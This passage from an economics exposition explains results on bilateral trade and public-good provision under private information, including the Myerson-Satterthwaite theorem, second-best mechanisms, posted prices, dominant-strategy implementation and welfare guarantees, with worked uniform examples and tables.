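where t runs over the range that the two intervals share. We can read this integral by treating t as a price. A buyer with a value of 0.7 and a seller with a cost of 0.4 would both accept any price between 0.4 and 0.7, and the length of that range, 0.3, is also their gain from trade. The probability that both would accept a price t is (1 − F2(t)) F1(t). Adding it up over all prices therefore gives the expected gain from trade, an identity that McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, derives. Honesty entitles the buyer to the part of this sum that lies in her range of values and the seller to the part that lies in his range of costs. Prices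 in both ranges count twice, but trade pays for them only once.

The integral is the smallest subsidy that makes efficient trade possible. In the running example it is 1/6, which is the whole expected gain from trade and also what the Groves rule without fees costs a backer on average. If buyers' values are instead uniform between 1/2 and 1, the expected gain is 7/24, but the smallest subsidy is still 1/6 because the designer can charge every buyer a fee of 1/8. Even a buyer with the lowest value, 1/2, gains that much on average from the Groves rule.

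### The theorem is already about averages

Myerson and Satterthwaite first state the result for a buyer who pays the seller directly, so payments balance in every outcome. Their proof compares the sum of the traders' average gains with the average gain from trade. It doesn't depend on the payments in any particular outcome, so the result also holds with a backer who breaks even on average. They make this explicit in their last section, where a third party stands between the traders. The smallest expected subsidy is the same, they write, "even if the subsidy is not lump-sum".

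Under the theorem's premises, exact balance and balance on average allow the same trading rules, as the conversion implies, so the theorem doesn't show that exact balance is more restrictive. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) prove this equivalence in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* for any independent distributions, including those partly or wholly concentrated on a few points.

To separate the two requirements, one has to change a premise, for instance by letting the traders' types be correlated.

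### The best that the pair can do

If efficient trade can't fund itself, the next question is which trades to give up. Suppose a mechanism lets buyers with value v trade a little more often. Every buyer with a higher value must then gain more, because she could report v, and in the running example a share 1 − v of buyers have higher values. Similarly, a share c of sellers have lower costs than c. A trade between v and c therefore produces v − c but obliges the mechanism to leave the traders (1 − v) + c in expected gains. The difference is

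(v − c) − (1 − v + c) = 2(v − c) − 1

So a trade adds money to the budget only if v exceeds c by more than 1/2, and the budget balances on average only if the gap between v and c averages at least 1/2 across all trades. With efficient trade the average gap is 1/3, so the budget falls short on average.

The mechanism has to drop some trades to raise that average. A trade's contributions to the budget and to the gains from trade both depend only on the gap v − c, so it is best to drop the trades with the smallest gaps. If trade occurs only when v exceeds c by at least d, the average gap is (1 + 2d)/3, which reaches 1/2 when d = 1/4.

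The second best therefore loses every trade with a gap below 1/4. These are 44 percent of the trades worth making, but they are the least valuable, so the average gain is still 9/64, or 84.4 percent of the first best.

A backer who wants a profit restricts trade further. Myerson and Satterthwaite's version, whom they call a broker, buys the object for v − 1/2 and sells it for c + 1/2 if both traders agree:

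| | Backer's average balance | Smallest gap at which they trade | Pairs that trade | Average gain from trade | Share of first best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient trade | −1/6 | 0 | 50% | 0.167 | 100% |
| Second best | 0 | 1/4 | 28% | 0.141 | 84% |
| Most profitable for the backer | +1/24 | 1/2 | 12.5% | 0.083 | 50% |

Longer negotiations don't recover the lost gains. McAfee credits Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere with showing that if bargaining can take time, the traders eventually make every efficient trade, but they lose as much from the delay as they would have lost from missed trades.

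### Splitting the difference

The midpoint game, also called splitting the difference, reaches the second best. Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed it in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* as a sale by sealed offers.

In the equilibrium from the opening example, the seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4, so his asks are spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. Suppose a buyer with value v who would bid b considers bidding slightly more. She picks up a few extra trades, each worth v − b to her, because the ask in those trades is about equal to her bid. But she also pays half of the increase on every trade she would have made anyway, which is every trade with an ask between 1/4 and b. The two effects cancel when

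v − b = (b − 1/4)/2

which gives b = 2v/3 + 1/12. The seller's problem is the mirror image. Together the two formulas produce the gap of 1/4 that the second best requires.

In the game, a buyer never pays without getting the object, which can happen under the rules the conversion produces. So in this example, the best result possible with a backer who breaks even on average is also possible without a backer.

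However, the rules do not make traders choose this equilibrium over the game's many others. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* reports eight experiments on this question. On the whole, the subjects captured a large part of the gains from trade, and their behaviour roughly matched the equilibrium with straight-line bids.

For other distributions, Myerson and Satterthwaite show how to find the second best when a regularity condition holds. The traders should trade when

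v − α(1 − F2(v))/f2(v) ≥ c + αF1(c)/f1(c)

where f1 and f2 are the densities and α is a number between 0 and 1, chosen so that the budget just balances. In the running example α is 1/3. The midpoint game won't generally reach the second best outside the uniform case.

### How much can private information cost?

A loss of 16 percent is moderate, but other distributions lose more. Liu and colleagues proved that with one buyer and one seller, the second best keeps at least half of the first best, and this guarantee has since been extended to matching markets. Earlier work had shown only that the share kept in the worst case lay between 31.7 and 73.6 percent.

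The proof of the lower bound puts a weight α on each unit of budget surplus. By a duality argument, it is enough to find, for every α, a trading rule whose gains plus α times its surplus come to at least half of the first best. The proof builds this rule one buyer value at a time, starting from the lowest. Each value begins with the trades of the value below it, and the procedure then adds trades with the cheapest sellers until the inequality for that value holds. Every trade added at a low value raises what buyers with higher values must receive, which makes the later inequalities harder to satisfy. Most of the proof shows that the procedure can still satisfy each one.

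In the extreme cases that come close to one half, nearly all sellers have costs close to 1 and nearly all buyers have values close to 0, but a few exceptional sellers have a cost of exactly 0 and a few exceptional buyers have a value of exactly 1. Only a trade between two exceptional traders leaves money over. The best mechanism uses that money to fund trades that involve at least one exceptional trader, and allows no trade between two ordinary traders.

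Few pairs in these cases would gain from trading. McAfee noticed the same pattern with exponential distributions, where the second best keeps a smaller share of the gains when sellers' costs tend to be high, which also makes the total gains smaller. The worst percentages therefore overstate how much money is lost.

The guarantee improves if the designer knows more about the traders. Liu, Qin and Wang (2026), in *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets*, show that the second best is at least 72.5 percent of the first best when the buyer's hazard rate never falls, as in the running example. The hazard rate at x is the chance that a value is about x, given that it is at least x. If each trader has only two possible types, the second best is at least 8/9 of the first best. According to *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets* (2026), the guarantee of one half also holds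 in a general class of markets where traders have separate private values for different goods.

### Types with gaps between them

A fixed price can be efficient when types have gaps between them, as in the earlier example of traders with two possible values each. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the price is 2, the seller's cost is 1 or 4, and the buyer's value is 0 or 3, all equally likely. If every cost between 1 and 4 and every value between 0 and 3 is also possible, however small the probability, efficient trade is impossible again.

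Gaps don't always help, though. In an example from Manea and Maskin's *Withholding and Damage in Bayesian Trade Mechanisms*, the seller's cost is 3 or some lower amount, and the buyer's value is 1 or 4, again all equally likely. If the lower cost is 0.5, three of the four pairs should trade. No single price suits all three, because the seller at 0.5 and the buyer at 1 need a price below 1, while the seller at 3 and the buyer at 4 need one above 3. The traders will report honestly only if they expect to gain at least 1.375 between them, but efficient trade produces only 1.25 on average. Under the second-best mechanism, the seller at 0.5 and the buyer at 1 trade only 80 percent of the time, which keeps 98 percent of the gains.

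### Sharing the ownership

In the running example, the shortfall comes from two types who are sure of their roles. A buyer with a value of 0 knows she will never sell, and a seller with a cost of 1 knows he will never buy. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) studies people who own an asset jointly and want it to go to whoever values it most, such as business partners who are separating or children dividing an estate.

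Suppose two partners own shares r1 and r2 of an asset, and each one's value for the whole asset is uniform between 0 and 1. Under efficient trade, a partner with value v ends up with the whole asset with probability v. If v is above her share, she expects to be a net buyer and would like to understate her value. If v is below her share, she expects to be a net seller and would like to overstate it. If v equals her share, she expects to buy as much as she sells, so she has no reason to lie. She also gains the least from taking part in this case, so if she is willing to join then, she is willing to join at any other value.

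The proof from above then applies with this middle type in place of the extreme ones. After every type has received the least that honesty and participation require, the average amount left over is

1/3 − (r1² + r2²)/2

| Shares | Left over on average |
|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | +0.083 |
| 70 / 30 | +0.043 |
| 79 / 21 | about 0 |
| 90 / 10 | −0.077 |
| 100 / 0 | −0.167 |

The last row shows the buyer and seller from the running example, whose shortfall is 1/6. Efficient trade funds itself as long as neither partner owns more than about 79 percent.

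A simple auction is enough for equal partners. Each submits a bid, and the higher bidder takes the asset and pays half of the average bid to the other partner. With uniform values, each partner bids 2v/3 + 1/6. Bids in the midpoint game have the same slope, but there the seller adds 1/4 and the buyer adds 1/12, and this difference causes trades to be lost. Equal partners don't know which side they will be on, so both add the same amount, halfway between those two, and the partner with the higher value always bids more. The auction works until one partner owns more than 57.7 percent. Beyond that, the smaller partner has to compensate the larger one with a fixed payment in advance.

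Cramton and colleagues studied the problem because the US Federal Communications Commission planned to hand out mobile phone licences by lottery. A lottery gives one winner full ownership, so the same impossibility applies to resale. They suggest that the applicants pool their chances before the lottery, as if each owned an equal share, and hold an auction among themselves.

With two assets, dividing ownership can make efficient trade harder to fund. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) studies two people who have separate private values for each asset and for the pair. In this setting, efficient trade is possible if and only if the cheapest Groves mechanism that everybody will join breaks even on average.

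Suppose each person owns one asset. If the pair is worth more than the two assets separately, efficient trade can fund itself for some distributions, because someone who needs the second asset to complete the pair may value it more than its owner does. If the pair is worth less than the two assets separately, efficient trade never funds itself. In that case, the owner who is hardest to persuade to take part values his own asset as highly as possible and the other at nothing, so he is again purely a seller.

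When one person owns both assets, the results are reversed. Assets that are worth more together should never be split, so the problem is the same as with a single object, and efficient trade is impossible. Assets that are worth less together can sometimes be traded efficiently, but only if the owner might be better off with one asset than with both, for example because patents carry maintenance fees.

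### Adding traders

Competition can also cover the shortfall. Suppose the seller's cost is uniform between 0 and 1 and a buyer's value is uniform between 0 and 3. With one buyer, the payments needed for efficient trade fall short by 7/18 on average, about 0.39. Suppose a second buyer with the same distribution joins. When trade is efficient, the buyer with the higher value pays the other buyer's value or the seller's cost, whichever is higher, and the seller receives the winner's value or 1, whichever is lower. Honest reporting is still best for everyone, and nobody loses by taking part. The mechanism now collects 7/54 more than it pays out on average, about 0.13, because competition between the buyers often pushes the price above 1, the most the seller can receive.

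Manea and Maskin credit Louis Makowski and Claudio Mezzetti with showing in 1993 that the theorem's conclusion can fail when there is a second buyer. But Cramton and colleagues prove that a sole owner can't trade efficiently with any finite number of buyers if the owner's and buyers' values all come from the same distribution.

In such cases the loss still shrinks quickly as the market grows. *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency* (Gresik and Satterthwaite, 1989) studies how fast. Cramton and colleagues quote an earlier calculation by Gresik and Satterthwaite in which, with uniform types and six traders on each side, the second-best mechanism keeps 99.31 percent of the gains from trade.

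An ordinary market does nearly as well. *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* (Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams, 1994) considers a market where m buyers and m sellers submit offers and the price equates reported demand and supply. In any equilibrium, each trader misreports by at most an amount proportional to 1/m. The inefficiency is at most proportional to 1/m², so doubling the number of traders on each side cuts this limit to a quarter.

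In this market every buyer pays the same price that every seller receives, so the budget balances in every outcome. Satterthwaite and Williams, in *The Optimality of a Simple Market Mechanism*, compare it with all Bayesian incentive-compatible mechanisms in which traders participate willingly and the budget needs to balance only on average. None of those mechanisms reduces inefficiency at a faster rate as the market grows, when each mechanism is judged by the distributions of traders' values that are worst for it.

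## Bilateral trade with dominant strategies: the cost of balance in every outcome

With one buyer and one seller, if honesty only has to be best on average, the second best is the same whether the budget balances on average or in every outcome. If honesty has to be a dominant strategy, requiring balance in every outcome lowers the gain the traders can reach. In the running example, they can still reach the second-best gain of 9/64 with a backer who breaks even on average, but only 1/8 without one.

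### A rule that breaks even on average

In the second best, the object changes hands whenever v is at least c + 1/4. The midpoint game produces those trades only if each trader shades by the right amount, which requires correct beliefs about the other. The following payments produce the same trades with honesty as a dominant strategy:

buyer pays c + 1/4

seller receives v − 1/4

If v is less than c + 1/4, there is no trade and no payment. As under the Groves rule, a trader's report affects whether they trade but not the price they face. Neither trader can lose, so even the ex post participation constraint holds.

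These payments follow a general pattern, which *Private Learning in Bilateral Trade* (Di Gregorio, Fusco and colleagues, 2026) describes for rules without lotteries, where nobody may lose and no money moves without a trade. The buyer pays the lowest value she could have reported and still traded, and the seller receives the highest cost he could have reported and still traded. The rule for who trades therefore determines the payments.

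On each trade the backer's balance is

(c + 1/4) − (v − 1/4) = 1/2 − (v − c)

The gap between v and c averages 1/2 across these trades, so the balance averages zero. If v is 0.7 and c is 0.4, the buyer pays 0.65, the seller receives 0.45 and the backer keeps 0.2. If v is 1 and c is 0, the buyer pays 0.25, the seller receives 0.75 and the backer adds 0.5, which is the most it can lose. The backer loses money on four trades in nine on average.

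Unlike the traders, the backer needs to know how values are distributed. If buyers' values are actually uniform between 1/2 and 1, the backer loses 1/96 per pair on average.

### Why dominance is free when balance on average is enough

This rule gives a stronger guarantee of honesty than the midpoint game, yet each type of trader has the same expected payoff under both. A buyer with a value of 0.75, for example, trades half the time and pays 0.25 on average in either case.

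This is true much more generally. In *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation*, Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues consider risk-neutral people with independent types, where each type is a single number that enters the person's utility linearly, as in bilateral trade. They prove that for any mechanism with Bayesian incentives there is one with dominant-strategy incentives that gives every type of every person the same expected gain. Expected total payments are also the same, so if the original mechanism broke even on average, the new one does too.

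The main difficulty is that a Bayesian mechanism may use a decision rule under which no payments can make honesty dominant. In the paper's example, two bidders each have a low or a high type, with equal probability. Each gets the object with probability 1/2 if their types match and 1/4 if they differ. Against a low rival, a high bidder therefore gets the object less often than a low bidder would, so honesty can't be dominant. Setting the probability to 3/8 for all four pairs of types removes the problem and keeps each type's average chance of winning at 3/8. The general proof uses the decision rule with the smallest average square among all those with the same averages. Under that rule, a higher type never lowers a person's chances, whatever the others report. Payments can then make honesty dominant while keeping the same averages as before.

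The new mechanism also satisfies the ex post participation constraint if the original one satisfied the interim constraint. In the trading example, only the payments need to change, because a higher value or a lower cost never prevents a trade.

But the theorem preserves only averages, so it doesn't keep the budget balanced in each outcome. Drexl and Kleiner (2015), in *Optimal private good allocation*, show the loss that can result when an object belongs to neither of two people, whose values for it are both uniform between 0 and 1. The efficient decision is worth 2/3 on average. Under Bayesian incentives, the designer can achieve it with exact balance. Under dominant strategies, the designer can achieve it with balance on average by running the pivotal mechanism and returning the expected surplus as fixed payments. If honesty must be dominant and no outcome may show a deficit, the best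 rule without lotteries gives the object to one person and lets the other buy it for 1/2, which is worth 5/8 on average.

### Why only posted prices remain

Suppose the buyer and seller have no outside funding, honest reporting must be a dominant strategy for both, and neither may lose in any outcome. Then money can change hands only if they trade, and the remaining question is how the price can depend on their reports.

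In a rule without lotteries, as with Groves payments, a trader's report can't change the price as long as they still trade. Suppose a buyer at 0.6 trades with a seller at 0.1, and a buyer at 0.9 trades with a seller at 0.4. The buyer at 0.9 must also trade with the seller at 0.1, since she could otherwise gain by reporting 0.6. This third trade has the same price as the first, because only the buyer's report differs, and the same price as the second, because only the seller's report differs. All three prices are therefore equal.

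The same argument applies to any two trades, so all trades happen at a single price p. A buyer with a value above p and a seller with a cost below p must trade, because each could get the price p by imitating someone who trades. The mechanism is therefore a posted price that each trader can accept or refuse.

Lotteries over prices also satisfy the conditions. If the designer draws a price at random without looking at the reports, honesty is still dominant and the budget still balances. To see that no other lottery works, let x(v, c) be the probability of trade. Dominance requires the buyer's gain to rise with her value at the rate x, and the seller's gain to fall with his cost at the same rate. Without a backer, the two gains must add up to the gain from trade:

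∫ x(z, c) dz + ∫ x(v, z) dz = (v − c) x(v, c)

where z runs from c to v in both integrals. If x is smooth, differentiating once with respect to v and once with respect to c cancels everything except

(v − c) ∂²x/∂v∂c = 0

So x is a function of v plus a function of c. It is zero when v equals c, so it must have the form F(v) − F(c), which is the probability that a price drawn from the distribution F falls between c and v.

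Hagerty and Rogerson (1987), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms*, showed that posted prices are essentially the only possibility. Their proof for lotteries relied on technical conditions such as smoothness, which Čopič and Ponsatí (2016) later removed in *Optimal robust bilateral trade*. In one of their examples, the traders exchange the object at the midpoint of their reports, but only with probability v − c. A trader who shades gets a better price but trades less often, and the two effects balance so that honesty is best whatever the other trader reports. Although this mechanism doesn't look like a posted price, it gives each trader, on average, exactly what a price drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 would.

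The result needs types without gaps. Suppose the seller's cost can only be 0 or 0.52, and the buyer's value only 0.48 or 1. Consider this rule:

| Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Chance of trade | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0 | 96% | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 96% | 0.52 |
| 0.48 | 0.52 | 0 | – |

Honest reporting is a dominant strategy, nobody loses by taking part, and the budget balances in every outcome. For example, a buyer with value 1 who faces a seller with value 0 gains 0.5 by reporting honestly and 0.96 × 0.52, or about 0.499, by reporting 0.48. No lottery over prices could produce these chances of trade, because no price suits both the pair in the first row and the pair in the third, so their chances of trade under a lottery could add up to at most 100 percent.

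With more than two traders, other rules are also possible. According to *Robust Double Auction Mechanisms*, Hagerty and Rogerson's conjecture that posted prices may be the only robust rule for any number of people is wrong. With two traders and several goods, a version of the result still holds. Hagen and Hernando-Veciana (2021) show in *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices* that someone must fix a bundle and its price in advance. Each trader then says how many bundles they want to trade, and they trade the smaller number.

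### What the traders lose

In the running example, a posted price p leads to a trade with probability p(1 − p), and the average gap on those trades is 1/2 at every price. The average gain is therefore p(1 − p)/2, which reaches its maximum of 1/8 at p = 1/2. A lottery over prices can't do better, because its average gain is a weighted average of theirs. For example, drawing the price uniformly between 0 and 1 gives an average gain of 1/12.

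| Average gain from trade (share of first best) | Balance on average | Balance in every outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian incentives | 9/64 (84.4%) | 9/64 (84.4%) |
| Dominant-strategy incentives | 9/64 (84.4%) | 1/8 (75%) |

So exact balance costs 1/64, or a ninth of the second-best gain. The threshold rule also has an average gap of 1/2, but 28 percent of pairs trade under it, compared with 25 percent under the fixed price. The fixed price also picks its trades less well:

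| Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Gap | Threshold rule | Fixed price of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.1 | no trade | trade |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | trade | trade |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | trade | no trade |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | trade | no trade |

The loss can be far larger with other distributions. Suppose values and costs lie between 0 and 1, the density of the buyer's value at x is proportional to e^(−10x), and that of the seller's cost is proportional to e^(−10(1−x)). Most buyers then have low values and most sellers have high costs. The pairs that should trade have an average gap of 0.09 between value and cost, and they are spread almost evenly along the range. A fixed price allows trade only when it lies between the buyer's value and the seller's cost, so even the best price, 1/2, achieves only 24 percent of the first-best gains from trade. If 20 replaces 10 in both densities,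 the share falls to 11 percent.

The buyer's hazard rate never falls in this example, so the second best is at least 72.5 percent of the first best. By the equivalence result, a backer who breaks even on average can achieve the second best with dominant strategies. Requiring exact balance therefore loses at least two thirds of the gains the traders could have had. But only about one pair in 2,400 has anything to gain from trade in this market, so the average loss per pair is tiny.

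Traders who want exact balance could instead give up dominant strategies and play the midpoint game. How well this works depends on how well they predict each other. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, Crawford (2015) replaces equilibrium with a model that experiments support better when people face a new game. A level-1 trader assumes that the other picks a number at random, a level-2 trader assumes that the other is at level 1, and so on. In the midpoint game, a level-1 buyer bids 2v/3 and a level-1 seller asks 2c/3 + 1/3, so they trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/2. Their average gain is 1/12, less than with a fixed price of 1/2. Level-2 traders shade less than equilibrium traders and do better than the second best. Crawford shows that if the designer can't observe the traders' levels and needs honest reports from all of them, only posted prices work. He calls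 the resulting loss "modest" in the uniform case.

The threshold rule is open to the same collusion as the plain Groves rule. If a buyer at 0.7 and a seller at 0.4 agree to report 1 and 0, their joint gain rises from 0.1 to 0.8 at the backer's expense. Hagen and Hernando-Veciana also study rules that are safe from such agreements, and find that prices must again be fixed in advance, although the buyer's price may differ from the seller's. With one object, a backer that has to break even must charge the buyer at least as much as it pays the seller, so two prices can't do better than one. The extra 1/64 is therefore available only if the traders can't coordinate their reports.

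### Does it help to allow a surplus?

If no backer is available to cover deficits, the traders could still agree to give up money in some outcomes. Leaving a surplus is a common way to keep honesty a dominant strategy when the decision concerns a public good or a ticket that nobody owns. In bilateral trade, whether a surplus helps depends on whether the rule uses lotteries.

Without lotteries, allowing a surplus never helps. To prove this, Drexl and Kleiner let p be the lowest value at which the buyer would trade with a seller whose cost is 0. A buyer who trades with a costlier seller would also trade with this one, so every buyer who trades has a value of at least p. Now take any trade between a buyer with value v and a seller with cost c, and suppose the seller had reported 0 instead. They would still have traded, the buyer would have paid at most p, and the seller would have received the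 same amount as before, which is at least c. Since deficits aren't allowed, c is at most p. Every trade therefore has c ≤ p ≤ v, so the traders would also have made it at a posted price of p, without giving any money away. Di Gregorio and colleagues prove that for any distribution of types, even a correlated one, some fixed price does at least as well as any such rule.

A rule that sometimes leaves a surplus and uses a lottery, trading with a probability below one, can beat every posted price. Schwartz and Wen (2018) gave an example with correlated values in *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade*. In November 2026, Babaioff and colleagues showed that correlation isn't necessary, as Schwartz and Wen had suspected it was.

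Their argument begins with two pairs that no single price can serve. Take the buyer at 0.48 with the seller at 0, and the buyer at 1 with the seller at 0.52, and suppose now that every type in between is also possible. Under any lottery over prices, the two pairs' chances of trade add up to 100 percent at most. Suppose we want each to trade 90 percent of the time. The difficulty arises when the buyer at 1 meets the seller at 0, because each of them could imitate the less eager type:

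- For a 90 percent chance of trade, the buyer need pay only 0.48 per unit of probability, since she could report 0.48. The seller must receive 0.52, since he could report 0.52. This part runs a deficit of 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036.
- If the rule lets this eager pair trade with certainty, it can charge the buyer her full value of 1 for the extra 10 percent and pay the seller his cost of 0. This part brings in 0.1.

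The pair as a whole leaves a surplus of 0.064. The 90 percent could rise to about 96 before the rule ran a deficit. A rule without lotteries would have to set it at 100, which would leave no extra probability to sell.

This shows that more trades are possible, but not that the traders benefit. When the buyer at 0.48 meets the seller at 0, the whole gain from trade becomes surplus. Babaioff and colleagues solve this by dividing the range of types into a grid with many steps and making trade slightly more likely for each further step between the two traders, while keeping all these chances above one half. Pairs one step apart still gain nothing, but pairs two steps apart keep more than half of their gain from trade.

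A posted price can lie between the two values in at most three of those two-step pairs. If the distribution spreads nearly all the gains evenly over a large number of such pairs, a fixed price captures a negligible share, while the new rule keeps more than half of them for the traders. Some independent distributions do this, with sellers mostly near the top of the grid and buyers mostly near the bottom. The traders' combined gain can exceed the gain from any exactly balanced rule by an arbitrarily large factor, and the same is true for each trader separately.

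No dominant-strategy rule that avoids deficits can guarantee any fixed share of the first-best gains for all independent distributions, even if we count the surplus as a gain. If pairs with a small gap between the buyer's value and the seller's cost are to trade often, pairs with larger gaps must trade more often, and after enough such steps the required probability exceeds one. But with a backer who breaks even on average, a rule can always achieve at least half of the first-best gains, because the second best does.

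The benefit of leaving a surplus is probably small in ordinary cases. Drexl and Kleiner compared the best rules with and without lotteries for allocating an object that neither person owns. Allowing lotteries made no difference in 97 percent of their simulated cases and never raised welfare by more than 0.9 percent. Whenever lotteries did help, the best rule left a surplus.

### Worst cases for welfare

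Much of the recent work measures performance by welfare, meaning the value of the object to whoever ends up with it. Welfare includes c when the seller keeps the object, so every rule looks better by this measure than by gains from trade. In the running example, first-best welfare is 2/3, and the fixed price gives 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8. The fixed price therefore achieves 94 percent of first-best welfare but only 75 percent of first-best gains. The second best achieves 96 percent of first-best welfare.

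A well-chosen fixed price can always guarantee a constant share of welfare, though not of the gains from trade. Dobzinski and Blumrosen first showed that the guaranteed share of welfare is at least one half, according to Dobzinski and Shaulker's *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2026). A decade of work narrowed the best guaranteed share to between 0.7292 and 0.73805. Lin, Dong and colleagues then found the exact number, 0.738024..., in *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* (2026), and checked the proof in the proof-checking language Lean. Jiang, Gao and Cai independently found the same number. No dominant-strategy rule that balances in every outcome and never makes anyone lose can guarantee more, since all such rules are lotteries over prices.

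In the markets that come closest to this limit, the buyer almost always has an ordinary value but very occasionally an enormous one, and the seller's costs are spread over the ordinary range. Neither a low nor a high price works well in these markets. A low price excludes many sellers even when the buyer's value is enormous, and those rare cases account for a substantial part of average welfare. A high price attracts every seller but excludes the buyer in all other cases.

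Lin and colleagues also show how the guaranteed share of the gains depends on their size. The best price secures at least 54 percent of the first-best gains if they equal the seller's average value for the object, 36 percent if they are a tenth of that value, and 26 percent if they are a hundredth. When buyer and seller draw their values from the same distribution, some price always secures about 85 percent of welfare. When the seller has two units to sell at a common price, the guarantee is below 72.91 percent.

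Requiring a dominant strategy for only one trader helps a little. Dobzinski and Shaulker let the buyer name a price, subject to a reserve price, which the seller accepts or refuses. The seller has a dominant strategy, the buyer has Bayesian incentives, and the rule always secures at least 0.746 of the maximum welfare.

With Bayesian incentives for both traders, the second best always secures about 0.888, as Liu, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Sharp Second-Best Welfare in Bilateral and Matching Markets*, prove. The figure rises to 0.911 if the buyer's hazard rate never falls, and both figures also hold in markets with many buyers and sellers. Combined with the equivalence result, this gives the worst-case cost of exact balance for one buyer and one seller:

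| Incentives and budget | Guaranteed share of first-best gains | Guaranteed share of first-best welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, either kind of balance | 50% | 88.8% |
| Dominant strategies, balance on average | 50% | 88.8% |
| Dominant strategies, balance in every outcome | none | 73.8% |

A fixed price and the second best do worst in different markets, so the difference of 15 percentage points is not the loss in any particular market.

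## Public goods: two people and large groups

Two neighbours are considering building a footbridge that costs 1. Each privately knows what the bridge is worth to them, and the two values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Both can use the bridge once it is built, so it is a public good. It is worth building when the two values add up to at least 1.

### Two neighbours and a bridge

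The problem is the trading example with different labels. Let v be the first neighbour's value and c be 1 minus the second neighbour's value. Then c is also uniform between 0 and 1, and the gain from building the bridge is v − c, so it is worth building when v is at least c. If the first neighbour pays p towards the bridge, the second pays the other 1 − p and gains p − c, just as a seller would at a price of p.

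The results for bilateral trade therefore carry over. Efficient building gives an average gain of 1/6, but if both neighbours can refuse after learning their values, it also needs an average subsidy of 1/6. Under the Groves rule, for example, each neighbour pays whatever part of the cost the other's value doesn't cover. With values of 0.7 and 0.6 they pay 0.4 and 0.3, which leaves 0.3 of the cost unpaid. The second best is to build only when the values add up to at least 1.25, which gives an average gain of 9/64.

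The midpoint game becomes a contribution game. Each neighbour offers a sum, they build if the offers add up to at least 1, and they split any excess equally. In one equilibrium, each offers 1/12 plus two thirds of his or her value, which achieves the second best. If honesty must be a dominant strategy and no backer is available, the posted price becomes a fixed division of the cost. The best division is half each, so the neighbours build when both values are at least 1/2, and together they gain 1/8 on average.

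### Fixed cost shares

Kuzmics and Steg (2016), in *On public good provision mechanisms with dominant strategies and balanced budget*, extend this result to any number of people, for rules without lotteries. They require dominant-strategy incentives, ex post participation and exact balance, and they assume at first that a person with the lowest possible value neither gains nor loses by taking part. The rule must then assign each person a fixed share of the cost, and the project goes ahead only if everyone's value is at least their share.

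When the project goes ahead, each person pays the lowest value they could have reported without stopping it. That amount can only fall as other people's values rise, so everybody pays least when all values are as high as possible. The payments must always add up to the cost, so if one person paid more than their minimum, someone else would have to pay less than theirs, which is impossible. Each person therefore pays the same amount whenever the project goes ahead.

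With more than two people, some rules that drop the assumption about the lowest value do not take this form. Suppose three neighbours want a bridge that costs 1, and their values are again uniform between 0 and 1. They build it when the first two values add up to at least 1.5, whatever the third's value is. The first neighbour pays 1.5 minus the second's value, the second pays 1.5 minus the first's value, and the third receives whatever is left after the bridge is paid for. If the first two values are 0.9 and 0.8, those neighbours pay 0.7 and 0.6, and the third gets 0.3. Honesty is a dominant strategy, nobody loses and the budget balances exactly.

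Kuzmics and Steg identify a weakness of every such rule: whenever it approves a project, at least one person could not have stopped it with any report. Such a rule is also never the best one. It can be replaced by a rule with fixed shares, where each person's share is the least he or she ever pays under the old rule. In the example, these shares are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the shares add up to more than the cost, they are lowered until they match it. Every project that the old rule approved still goes ahead, because everybody's value was at least his or her minimum payment. Any additional project is worth at least its cost, because everybody's value covers his or her share. In the example, the chance of building rises from 1/8 to 1/4, and the average gain from 0.15 to 0.25. Equal shares of 1/3 raise the average gain further, to 0.30.

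The result also covers projects that harm some people. If a landowner wants to build on a forest, each neighbour's compensation is a fixed sum, and the landowner pays the total. A single neighbour whose harm exceeds his compensation can stop the plan, even if the landowner would be willing to pay him more.

### Why large groups raise so little

Fixed shares require unanimity, so they work badly in large groups. Suppose 100 people, whose values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, consider a project that costs 0.25 per head. Their values almost always add up to about twice the cost. But the chance that all 100 value the project at 0.25 or more is 0.75^100, or about one in 3 trillion.

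More flexible payments don't solve the problem. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that when a yes-or-no decision needs everybody's agreement and types are independent, under mild conditions the chance of an efficient "yes" goes to zero as the group grows. Rob (1989), in *Pollution claim settlements under private information*, reached the same conclusion for a polluting plant whose neighbours have claims to compensation.

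For uniform values, the reasoning behind the second best in bilateral trade also shows how much money a group could raise. Letting the project go ahead slightly more often for a person with the value v brings in v, but it costs 1 − v in gains left to people with higher values. The net effect on the budget is

v − (1 − v) = 2v − 1

The group's average total payment is therefore the average of the sum of 2v − 1 over its members, with the sum counted as zero when the project does not go ahead. This average is largest if the project goes ahead exactly when the sum is positive, which means when the average value in the group is above 1/2.

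Each person's 2v − 1 averages zero and has a variance of 1/3. For n people, the sum is close to a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √(n/3). If we count negative sums as zero, the average of such a distribution is its standard deviation divided by √(2π), so

most that the group can raise = √(n/3) / √(2π) ≈ 0.23 √n

most per head ≈ 0.23 / √n

For 100 people, this maximum is 0.023 per head, against a cost of 0.25, and reaching it requires turning the project down half the time. If the project always went ahead, 2v − 1 would average zero and the group would contribute nothing.

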